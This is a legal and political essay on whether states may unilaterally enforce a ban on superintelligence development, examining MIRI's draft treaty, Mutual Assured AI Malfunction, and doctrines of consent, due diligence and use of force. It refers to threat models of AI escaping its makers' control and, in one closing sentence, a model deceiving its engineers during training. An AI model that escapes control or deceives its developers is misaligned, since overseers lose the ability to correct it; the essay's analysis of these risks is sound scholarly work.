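# Legitimacy and Consent Objections to Unilateral Enforcement of AI Nonproliferation

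## What enforcing a ban on other states would mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers fear that the first such system would escape its makers' control and kill everyone, while some strategists fear that it would obey its makers and give one government power over all the others. Both fears have led to proposals for AI nonproliferation, which means preventing more states or groups from developing a specified level of AI, whether or not the state preventing them gives it up too. Such a ban could rest on the agreement of every government, but several of the best-known proposals would allow unilateral enforcement, in which one state or bloc imposes the ban on others without their consent or authorisation from the UN Security Council. The dispute over unilateral enforcement is more about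 whether anyone is entitled to stop a state from doing something it never promised not to do than about how to stop it.

Suppose State A leads a bloc whose members have signed a treaty banning superintelligence, and State B never signed. State B's national laboratory begins a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, on a larger scale than the treaty allows. State B's government says the project is safe and peaceful, and that the model will design drugs and run the power grid. State B has not attacked or threatened anyone. State A does not believe the project is safe, and thinks that if State B is wrong, there will be no chance to correct the mistake.

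Someone can accept that State A may withhold AI chips from State B without accepting harsher forms of enforcement. State A can refuse to sell State B the chips or the machines that make them, and press other suppliers to refuse as well. It can also impose sanctions, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa denials. These measures harm State B but leave its data centre running. Harsher measures include planting malicious code that corrupts the training run or ruins the hardware, seizing the chips from a ship or using soldiers to seize them on State B's territory, and bombing the data centre.

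Enforcement could also go further than air strikes. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney ranks the steps China might take against an American superintelligence project. In order of escalation, they include deniable sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He doesn't recommend any of them, and he thinks each is less likely than the one before.

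### The draft treaty

The most detailed plan for enforcing a ban exists in two closely related drafts. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law". In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published the second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which kept much of the wording and rebuilt the institutions around the United States and China. The idea of using force to enforce a ban predates both drafts. In a 2023 article for *Time*, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Yudkowsky wanted the signatories of a moratorium to "be willing to destroy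 a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance reporting and are open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation every year. They estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model that the American company OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. So if State B's run is the size of gpt-oss-120B's, it is about five times over the limit but no bigger than a run OpenAI has already completed.

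Under Article II of both drafts, the parties assume that a project aims at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without authorisation from the treaty's technical body, even if State B says the project is peaceful. State A has to show only the size of the run and the lack of a permit, not what State B intends or what the finished model could do. This is reasonable if, as the MIRI team argues, no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It also means that State A judges State B by a presumption that State B had no part in writing.

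Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Each also promises to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to prevent such development in states outside the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* points out that this last promise does not oblige a signatory to enforce the ban on non-signatories. A member of State A's bloc may therefore decline to join the air strike, though presumably it may not warn State B about it.

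The drafters took the first article of the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their model and deliberately made theirs stricter. The nuclear treaty survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built the bomb, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence ban would not survive even one such case, since a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would hold only until the next country caught up, likely in a couple of years. If those estimates are right, a treaty that left State B alone would fail to prevent a breakout.

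Article I also affects State B before any forbidden training run begins. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. *Article I*, from If Anyone Builds It, justifies the exclusion as "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Under Article VI of the same draft, sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties face a presumption of denial. The mildest enforcement step therefore applies to State B for as long as it stays outside the treaty, regardless of what it has done.

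Force enters with Article XII. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, and in almost the same words in the MIRI version, a party may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or "imminently intends" to. It makes no difference whether the target has joined the treaty. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must be a last resort. Outside emergencies, the acting state should first try milder means:

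- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on assets
- visa bans
- an appeal to the Security Council

If those fail, it may turn to what both drafts call Protective Actions: cyber operations to sabotage the work, seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy hardware. MIRI's summary also lists the sanctions among the actions that Article XII authorises, and in that wider sense Protective Actions range from visa bans to air strikes.

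Under the proposal, the party that holds the evidence decides and acts without anyone's prior permission, and answers for it later. The proposed legal basis is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The proposal describes the action as pre-emptive, a word that usually means force against an attack about to happen. Whether the action would be lawful is a separate question.

The article limits what the acting state may do. That state may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for changing a regime, and it may not occupy land permanently. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders considerable discretion. At the start, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The action ends when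 the treaty's institutions certify that the forbidden work has ceased, when the surrender or destruction of the chips is verified, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed. The other parties agree not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression, but State B has not agreed to any of these terms.

Afterwards an Executive Council reviews what happened. The two drafts differ most here.

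| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | International Superintelligence Agency, with a Technical Secretariat | A coalition of the parties, with a Coalition Technical Body |
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members | At first, the United States and China |
| How the Council decides | By majority on most matters | By consensus |
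| Where the review goes | To the Conference of the Parties, in which each party has one vote | No further than the Council |

If the Council finds that a Protective Action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can demand extra monitoring of the offending state, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or even recommend Protective Actions against it. Under the book's draft, a majority could reach that finding against any member. The consensus rule in the MIRI version would seem to let the United States or China, the two states most able to bomb a data centre on another continent, block a finding against itself. In both drafts, only a party may lodge a complaint that someone has misused Article XII, so State B could not lodge one over the destruction of its laboratory.

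Joining and then leaving would not help State B either. Under Article XV of the book's draft, a state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during those months. It also remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for writing all this down, which similar agreements leave unsaid. A threat deters better if everyone knows its terms, and writing down a power allows its limits to be written down too. They say the threat is meant for actors who wrongly think that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. If State A is right about the danger, State B is such an actor. As precedents they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010; the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998; and the Israeli and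 American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They claim only that precedents show a measure to be politically and practically feasible. They are right to limit the claim, because precedents are not evidence that states were entitled to act as they did.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang described a form of enforcement that can begin without a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to overpower every rival, perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons, or might lose control of the system, which would endanger them just as much. Rivals could not rely on a promise of good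 behaviour, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first through covert action and cyberattacks, then if necessary by striking data centres, and as a last resort through wider hostilities. A government that expected this response would not try to build superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat alone might be enough.

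MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a state threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone rather than to retaliate afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human doing the research.

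Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as an account of deterrence, not a call to attack. Rivals would have reason to sabotage each other's projects even if no one had named the practice, and Hendrycks and Khoja want to make this "unstructured preemption" more stable through escalation steps that rivals understand, talks about red lines, and inspections. They say that critics who object to the risk of war are mostly objecting to the race itself.

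This is a fair defence, but MAIM is still not purely descriptive. Delaney distinguishes two claims that the original paper defended: a prediction that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that people help bring about such a balance. Hendrycks and Khoja also make moral judgements. They write that if a rival crossed the line into intelligence recursion, disruption "would clearly be warranted". When analysts at the RAND Corporation objected that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", the two replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argued that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and might even count as an act of war.

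The strength of that reply depends on what kind of country State B is. It has force if State B is a great power trying to dominate the others. If State B is a middling country that wants better medicines, State A can hardly claim to be resisting conquest. It has to appeal to the other danger, that State B will lose control of what it makes, but then it is defending itself against an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja do appeal to this danger; they think that even the allies of a state attempting a recursion would have good reason for grave concern.

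MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a mutual scheme in which the United States and China each deter the other and each hold back at home. That is a kind of reciprocity, though it rests on fear of sabotage rather than a promise. It extends only to states that could sabotage a superpower, so a small State B would live under a threat it could not make in return.

### Winning the race and forbidding others to follow

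MAIM would mainly deter a state that hopes to build superintelligence first and use its lead to control what everyone else may build. The closest thing to a primary statement of this hope is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. He considers an early arms-control treaty fanciful because a lead of even a few months would be so valuable that no one would keep to the treaty. Instead, he wants the United States and its democratic allies to get perhaps two years ahead, so that they have time to slow down when safety requires it. The United States, he argues, should then "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

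In Aschenbrenner's plan, once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them, if they accept nonproliferation and safety rules. He models this deal on the nuclear order, in which, by his account, the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in return for a nonproliferation regime ultimately backed by American military power.

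Aschenbrenner does not say outright that other countries may never have superintelligence. Opponents of the idea are blunter. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, draw on Aschenbrenner and on Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races ahead and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They consider this unacceptably dangerous and favour a halt coordinated by all the main powers. Their description is harsher than Aschenbrenner's own language, but it fits a regime that the winner designs and its armed forces guarantee.

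The draft treaty would create a symmetrical ban, which binds the enforcer as well as everyone else. It is symmetrical only in what it prohibits, because its parties keep supervised chips that non-parties may not have at all. A state that won the race and then forbade others to follow would be imposing an asymmetrical ban, keeping the AI it denies to others. MAIM is symmetrical among the powers that can hurt one another and much less so for everyone else. A symmetrical ban demands that State B forgo something State A has also forgone, while an asymmetrical ban demands that State B indefinitely accept State A's possession of a power that State A considers too dangerous for anyone else.

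### Legality, legitimacy and consent

In comparing these futures, Barnett and Scher list "international legitimacy" among the advantages of a coordinated halt and "breaking international norms" among the drawbacks of the American project. "Legitimate" can mean several things, and arguments about enforcement go wrong when the meaning changes partway through.

Legality means complying with existing international law. Normative legitimacy means having the moral right to make and enforce a rule. Perceived legitimacy means being widely believed to have that right, and this belief can be mistaken. State consent means a government has freely accepted an obligation, usually by treaty. The four often occur together, since a treaty that a state has freely joined is normally lawful, and people tend to respect it for that reason. But one can also exist without the others, as four versions of the quarrel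 with State B show.

Suppose State A stops selling chips to State B, and no agreement obliges it to sell. State A cites danger, but everyone can see that this is a pretext for protecting its own drug companies from competition. Its decision is legal but has no other justification.

Suppose instead that State B's ruler willingly signs the treaty in return for a comfortable retirement abroad, and that the treaty lets State A level the whole district around the data centre. Although State B's government has consented, levelling the district would still violate the laws of war, which no government can waive on behalf of its civilians, and hardly anyone would think it right.

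State A could forge evidence that State B's model is days from escaping, then bomb the laboratory. If other governments believed the forgery and approved of the attack, they would see it as legitimate even though it was unlawful, State B had never agreed to it, and State A knew it was groundless.

In the remaining version, the one defenders of enforcement have in mind, State B's run really would have ended in catastrophe. State A knew this, had tried everything milder, and wrecked the machines by cyberattack without killing anyone. On many moral views, it had the right to do so. But State B had accepted no ban, and suppose the law offered no ground for the attack. A successful intervention also tends to destroy the evidence that it was needed. Because the catastrophe never came, most of the world concluded that a strong country had bullied a weaker one.

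The definition requires consent to be free. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines the offer to America's defeated rivals and writes that they will know "their only option is to come to the table". If State B signed a treaty in that position, it would have accepted an obligation in some sense, but it could reasonably deny that it had done so freely.

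## Whether a state can be bound by a ban it never accepted

State B's main legal argument starts from sovereignty and has four steps.

1. A state may do anything that no rule binding on it forbids.
2. No such rule forbids developing advanced AI.
3. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and State B never joined the ban.
4. State B therefore does no legal wrong by starting its training run.

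This conclusion concerns only legality, so State B could be within its rights and still be reckless. State A may likewise respond in any way that no rule forbids, which may well include withholding its chips. But if the argument is sound, State A cannot treat State B as a lawbreaker. In a post defending its draft agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team writes of "illicit" research programmes and "rogue" states outside the coalition. A state that ignores an agreement among other states is not rogue in any legal sense unless some other rule binds it.

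### Freedom as the starting point

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, meaning that they have equal legal standing, though not equal power. Tuvalu and the United States have the same legal capacity to accept or refuse an obligation, and neither can make law for the other.

The usual authority for the first step is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey arrested the French officer who had been on watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, and prosecuted him. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule giving it the right to try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in 1927 that France had to identify a rule prohibiting the prosecution. The judges reasoned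 that states make the law that binds them, through treaties and custom, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". On that reasoning, State A must identify a rule prohibiting State B's training run.

The same judgment gives a state much less freedom to act abroad. Unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". State B is therefore presumed free to train a model on its own soil, but State A needs a rule permitting it to interfere there. State A has more freedom to act at home. The MIRI team wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to a non-party to continue forbidden work. State A would be in roughly Turkey's position if it arrested such a researcher at its own airport, but not if its agents seized the researcher in State B's capital.

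*Lotus* is a weaker authority than its fame suggests, because the judges split six to six and the president's casting vote decided the case. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen raised another objection in his dissent from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. He argued that the *Lotus* judges had never contemplated a single state able to wipe out itself and all the others. On this view, the independence of states presupposes that states go on existing, so it cannot include a freedom to destroy them all. The argument applies at least as well to State B, which might destroy everyone by mistake, as to a nuclear power, which would have to decide to do so. But the majority in 1996 found no comprehensive ban on using nuclear weapons in either treaty or custom. And the objection helps State A only if State A can show that the run might kill everyone, which State B denies.

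A later case comes closer to State B's situation. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming the contras, the rebels fighting its government. The United States complained, among other things, that Nicaragua had built up its armed forces far beyond its needs, and argued that this proved it meant to attack its neighbours. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice called it "irrelevant and inappropriate" to rule on that complaint. The court held in paragraph 269 that international law has no rules limiting "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to "all States without exception".

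If State B's model counts as a weapon, this passage protects it. State B's claim is no weaker if the model is a civilian tool for designing drugs and running the power grid, because the Court also treated a state's choice of economic system as part of the sovereignty "on which the whole of international law rests".

Still, the passage has limits. The United States had withdrawn from the case after losing on jurisdiction, so nobody argued the other side. The words "or otherwise" leave room for obligations that do not come from a treaty. Paragraph 269 also was not written for an activity that might injure other countries without anyone choosing it, since Nicaragua's tanks would hurt nobody unless its government chose to use them.

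Little in the law on AI itself contradicts State B. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's survey of the most prominent efforts at international AI governance, which found that the G7 members had joined all of them and more than a hundred states had joined none. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, is not binding. Member states did not want an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Global Digital Compact they adopted later that year does not mention one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, contains nothing specific on the risk of extinction. Any rule against State B's project would therefore have to come from a more general body of law.

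### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The most likely basis for binding a state to a ban it never accepted is an old limit on what states may do within their own territory. In the 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was sending fumes into Washington State. The tribunal that arbitrated the dispute held in 1941 that no state may let fumes from its territory injure another state if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly in 1949 in the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held that no state may knowingly allow the use of its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

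The International Court of Justice built on both decisions in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which said that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. Custom grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary by the UN's information centre for Western Europe, stresses that these duties therefore apply to every state, including those outside the climate treaties. That is a problem for State B's argument, because its second step requires that no binding rule exist in either treaty or custom.

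The duty is one of conduct, not result. A state does not break it just because harm occurs, but it must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent harm. According to the Court, that includes:

- assessing the risk in advance, and notifying and consulting other states where appropriate
- passing laws that cover private companies as well as public bodies, and enforcing them
- looking for the scientific information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm would be
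- taking precautions under uncertainty, since a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has already failed in its duty

Rich and technically able states must do more than poor ones, and the requirements increase with the probability and seriousness of the harm.

If all this applied to AI, State B would have to investigate whether the model might escape control, notify and consult the states that might be harmed, and supervise the laboratory, all before the run began. Whether it does apply is unsettled. Eric Talbot Jensen's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2026) notes that the Court confined its demanding standard to environmental harm. For cyber operations, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a widely used restatement of the law, recognises a much weaker duty. That duty applies only when a state has actual knowledge and the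 harm meets a high threshold, and it does not oblige the state to monitor its networks. A contributor to Just Security, an online law journal, writes only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed on their territory. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, took up due diligence as a general subject in 2025. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, the Commission's first report on the subject appeared in April 2026.

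The basic duty probably does extend to AI. *Corfu Channel* concerned mines, not pollution, and it would be odd if the law covered smoke drifting over a border but not a machine that could kill the people on the other side. But the detailed requirements of impact assessment and prior notification developed over decades of environmental disputes, so State B could accept the basic duty while denying that those procedures apply to AI.

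Druzin and colleagues offer a way around that difficulty based on human rights. They begin with the precautionary principle, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They cite a Vanuatu diplomat who, speaking for states that might disappear under the sea, told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law because states have written it into treaties on the environment, chemicals, biotechnology and food safety.

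Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life, which binds all states as custom. It requires states to protect people against "reasonably foreseeable threats" as well as to refrain from killing. The threat need not be human, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats to life. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for serious damage abroad that begins on its own territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must license and supervise work on AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

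Druzin and colleagues acknowledge authorities against their position. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle, and at least one scholar confines it to the environment. The human-rights half of their argument is stronger but also has weaknesses. In a case they cite, the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to Australian islanders from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead, but found no violation of the right to life. The extension to AI is the three lawyers' own inference, and they leave open what form regulation should take.

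Even if they are right, a duty to regulate AI is not the same as a duty not to build it. The first could lead to the second, because the Court requires more care when the possible harm is more serious, and no harm is more serious than extinction. If no available precaution could make a training run safe, due care might require cancelling it. But the Court relied on reports from a scientific panel set up by governments when it called the risk of climate change "indisputably established", and Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists have reached no such consensus on AI. State B also does not have to prove that its project is safe. Some scholars think the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof in this way, but the Court refused to shift it in a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. Customary law certainly contains no limit of 10²⁴ operations, and no presumption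 that anyone who exceeds that limit is building superintelligence.

The second step therefore needs amending. State B is allowed to develop advanced AI, but it must take care, and it could be breaking the law if it ignores serious warnings. The same duty applies to State A's own laboratories.

### What a breach would allow State A to do

Even a clear breach by State B would not give State A a general right to punish it, as the *Corfu Channel* judgment shows. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the British ships, and it held Albania liable for the deaths and damage. But three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to collect the mines as evidence. The Court rejected Britain's defence of the sweep and found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had breached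 its own duty to other states.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the Nicaragua case. The United States complained that Nicaragua had broken a promise to hold free elections. The judges doubted that the promise was legally binding. Even if it was, they held, Nicaragua had made it to the Organization of American States, and the United States had no authority to enforce it on the organisation's behalf, let alone by methods the organisation could not have used itself. On the accusation that Nicaragua had violated human rights, the Court accepted that a state cannot violate them with impunity merely because it has made no commitment to respect them, but held that force was not the proper way to secure that respect. This matters for the argument from the right to life, which relies on the same kind of obligation.

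A breach ordinarily gives other states a legal claim to demand that the wrongdoer stop and make good the damage. The Court's climate opinion widens the class of states that can do this. As Jensen explains, the opinion treated the duty to protect the climate as owed to the whole international community, so any state may invoke a breach, even if it has not suffered special harm. By analogy, State A could complain about State B's laboratory without having been injured itself. But invoking a state's responsibility only means making a claim against it. State A would need a separate justification, such as self-defence, to bomb State B's data centre. Countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to a breach, have their own limits.

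The duty to consult also does not give other states a veto. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover dangerous activities that international law does not prohibit. If consultation fails, the state where the activity takes place must still take its neighbours' interests into account, but it may go ahead.

State A can reply that a right to compensation is useless if everyone is dead, and that a legal order offering only remedies after the event is badly suited to a disaster that can happen only once. This is a good reason to want a rule allowing earlier action, but it does not show that the duty of care already contains one.

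### Treaties, custom and the Security Council

The third step rests on Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the rules about how treaties work. Under Article 34, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State" unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts that obligation in writing. So the draft superintelligence treaty could oblige State A's allies, which signed it, to deny chips to State B, but it could not make State B's training run a breach of the treaty.

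The MIRI team seems to recognise that consent would be better. It says the best way to deal with non-parties is to bring them into the agreement, and proposes offering them access to the coalition's computers, technical help and cost-sharing. But where the draft extends Protective Actions to non-parties, it only records what the parties intend to do, which does not amount to State B's consent.

A state that joined and then left is in a weaker position than State B. The Vienna Convention normally releases a departing state from further obligations, but it lets a treaty provide otherwise. A state that signed the draft would have accepted that Protective Actions could be taken against it even after it left. It is harder to say whether any state can validly agree in advance to an attack on its own territory.

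One way the treaty's ban could come to bind State B is through custom. If nearly all states stopped building superintelligence, and did so because they thought the law required it, the ban could become a customary rule. State B could still exempt itself by objecting consistently while the rule was forming. The nuclear precedent suggests that this process would not be quick. Almost every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet after more than fifty years the three nuclear-armed states that never joined still do not accept that it obliges them to disarm, and no international court has held that it does. If the MIRI team's fears are justified, State A cannot wait that long.

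The other way is through the Security Council, which is the best counterexample to the idea that a state must accept each new rule for itself. In April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, it ordered every state not to help non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such groups, and to control the relevant materials and exports. The Council imposed these duties without a treaty, so national parliaments had no chance to refuse to ratify one.

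Several governments protested that the Council was legislating. They argued that the Charter gives it power to deal with particular threats, whereas Resolution 1540 laid down general rules, with no end date, for countries that had threatened nobody. General rules belong in treaties, which states may refuse. Five of the Council's fifteen members have a permanent veto, and those five were also the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, which had stayed out of that treaty, said it would not accept obligations from agreements it had not joined. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, shared the worry about lawmaking but voted for the resolution.

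Supporters replied that terrorists might exploit the gap in the law long before states could agree on a treaty to close it. The UN Charter does not confine a "threat to the peace" to one country or one crisis, and when a trade in nuclear technology runs through a dozen countries, an order to a single state cannot end the threat. Supporters could also point out that the obligation did rest on consent, because every UN member agrees in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

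This reply is legally sound, so Resolution 1540 is not strictly an exception to the rule that treaties bind only their parties. It binds UN members through the Charter, a treaty they have accepted. But their consent is weak, because a country that joined the UN on gaining independence in 1960, for example, accepted the Council's authority over peace and security and can hardly have had the regulation of computing in mind.

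Resolution 1540 is also an incomplete model for AI because it targets non-state groups and leaves governments' own weapons programmes to other rules. An AI version might require State B to police private companies, but it would not cover State B's national laboratory. For that, State A would find a better model in the orders the Council has given to particular states. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, although enrichment does not in itself breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iran insisted, as State B does, that its programme was peaceful. The comparison is imperfect, since Iran had joined that treaty and inspectors had found that it had concealed nuclear work. Still, the order shows that the Council can forbid a state to do something that was previously lawful.

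If the Council gave State B such an order, the argument from sovereignty would fail at its second step, but only if State B could not block the order. Any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution against itself or an ally. A ban imposed by the Council would also not be unilateral enforcement. If the Council has declined to impose a ban, State A cannot claim the Council's authority to enforce one.

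### Consent obtained by threats

State A might instead try to threaten State B into signing. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by "the threat or use of force" in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. A void treaty never had legal effect, so State B would not have to withdraw from it. In 1973, in a dispute between Britain and Iceland over fishing limits, the International Court of Justice accepted that modern law contains this rule. But the Court refused to apply the rule because Iceland had made only vague allusions to pressure from the Royal Navy, and a state that wants to escape its signature has to prove the threat.

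Article 52 covers force but not economic or political pressure. When governments negotiated the Convention in 1968 and 1969, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover such pressure too. Western governments resisted, fearing that almost any hard bargain would then be open to challenge, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. So if State B signs because it cannot otherwise buy chips, or because sanctions are ruining it, the treaty is probably valid. Most of the pressure the MIRI team proposes is of this kind, including a ban on importing AI services from outside the coalition.

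The threat of a military strike is harder to classify. Article 52 applies only if the threat is unlawful, so whether State B's signature is valid depends on whether State A would have had the right to carry out the strike. State A might add that it threatened to destroy a training run, not to punish State B for refusing to sign, and that State B could have cancelled the run and stayed outside the treaty. This argument has some merit, but not much if non-parties may not own the chips at all. State B would then have to give up its hardware or sign the treaty to avoid a strike, and could reasonably claim that the threat procured its signature.

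In 1946 the United States proposed this kind of bargain. It offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, with inspections and punishments that no state could veto, and to give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, thought it should not be free to refuse. In an October 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that if Moscow would not join an international government willingly, the West should apply pressure, "even to the extent of risking war". He expected the threat to succeed because only one side had the bomb, and he thought the alternative was a war in which both sides had it. In a 1959 BBC interview he acknowledged that he had meant the threat seriously because, he said, nobody can threaten without being prepared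 to have the bluff called.

Russell's case is a strong test of the rule because his motives were better than those of most people who threaten war. He wanted a single authority to hold the bombs, not a permanent American monopoly, so the eventual arrangement would have bound the United States too. His fear of an arms race was reasonable, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949. But the war he thought inevitable has not come in the eighty years since, and a government that acted on his prediction might have started it.

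The Vienna Convention did not yet exist, but the UN Charter already prohibited threats of force. If Stalin had signed under such an ultimatum, the Soviet Union could have argued that its consent was void from the start, however sensible the terms. In practice, the argument might have come too late. Russell's scheme required Soviet consent only once, when the Soviet Union joined, because afterwards the international authority would have had the bombs and Moscow would not. Until the authority had them, the treaty would have held only as long as the Soviet government believed the threat.

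## Whether force may lawfully be used to stop another state's AI project

A threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be, so State A may lawfully threaten to bomb State B's data centre only if bombing it would be lawful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, urged American policymakers to hold an exercise testing "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. The recommendation does not specify the kind of intervention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, a Futurism article apparently about the same report, took it to include strikes on Chinese data centres.

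### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence" or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Bombing a data centre is a use of force under any interpretation. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list only three exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

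State A might first deny that it needs an exception. It wants no territory and would leave State B's government in place, so it could say that its strike threatens neither State B's territorial integrity nor its political independence. Article XII of the draft treaty, which rules out annexation and regime change, would fit this argument. Britain used a version of it in the *Corfu Channel* case to defend its minesweeping in Albanian waters, and the court rejected it. Most lawyers also reject it, because smaller states had the references to territorial integrity and political independence added to the Charter in 1945 to strengthen the ban on force, not to leave room for short raids.

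State A's allies also cannot authorise the strike among themselves. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Article XII therefore cannot create a right to strike State B, though it can set out how its parties would use such a right if it already existed.

A strike would be lawful if State B's government gave consent that covered it. For example, State B might ask State A to destroy the machines if an armed group seized the laboratory, or if State B's engineers realised halfway through the run that the model was deceiving them.

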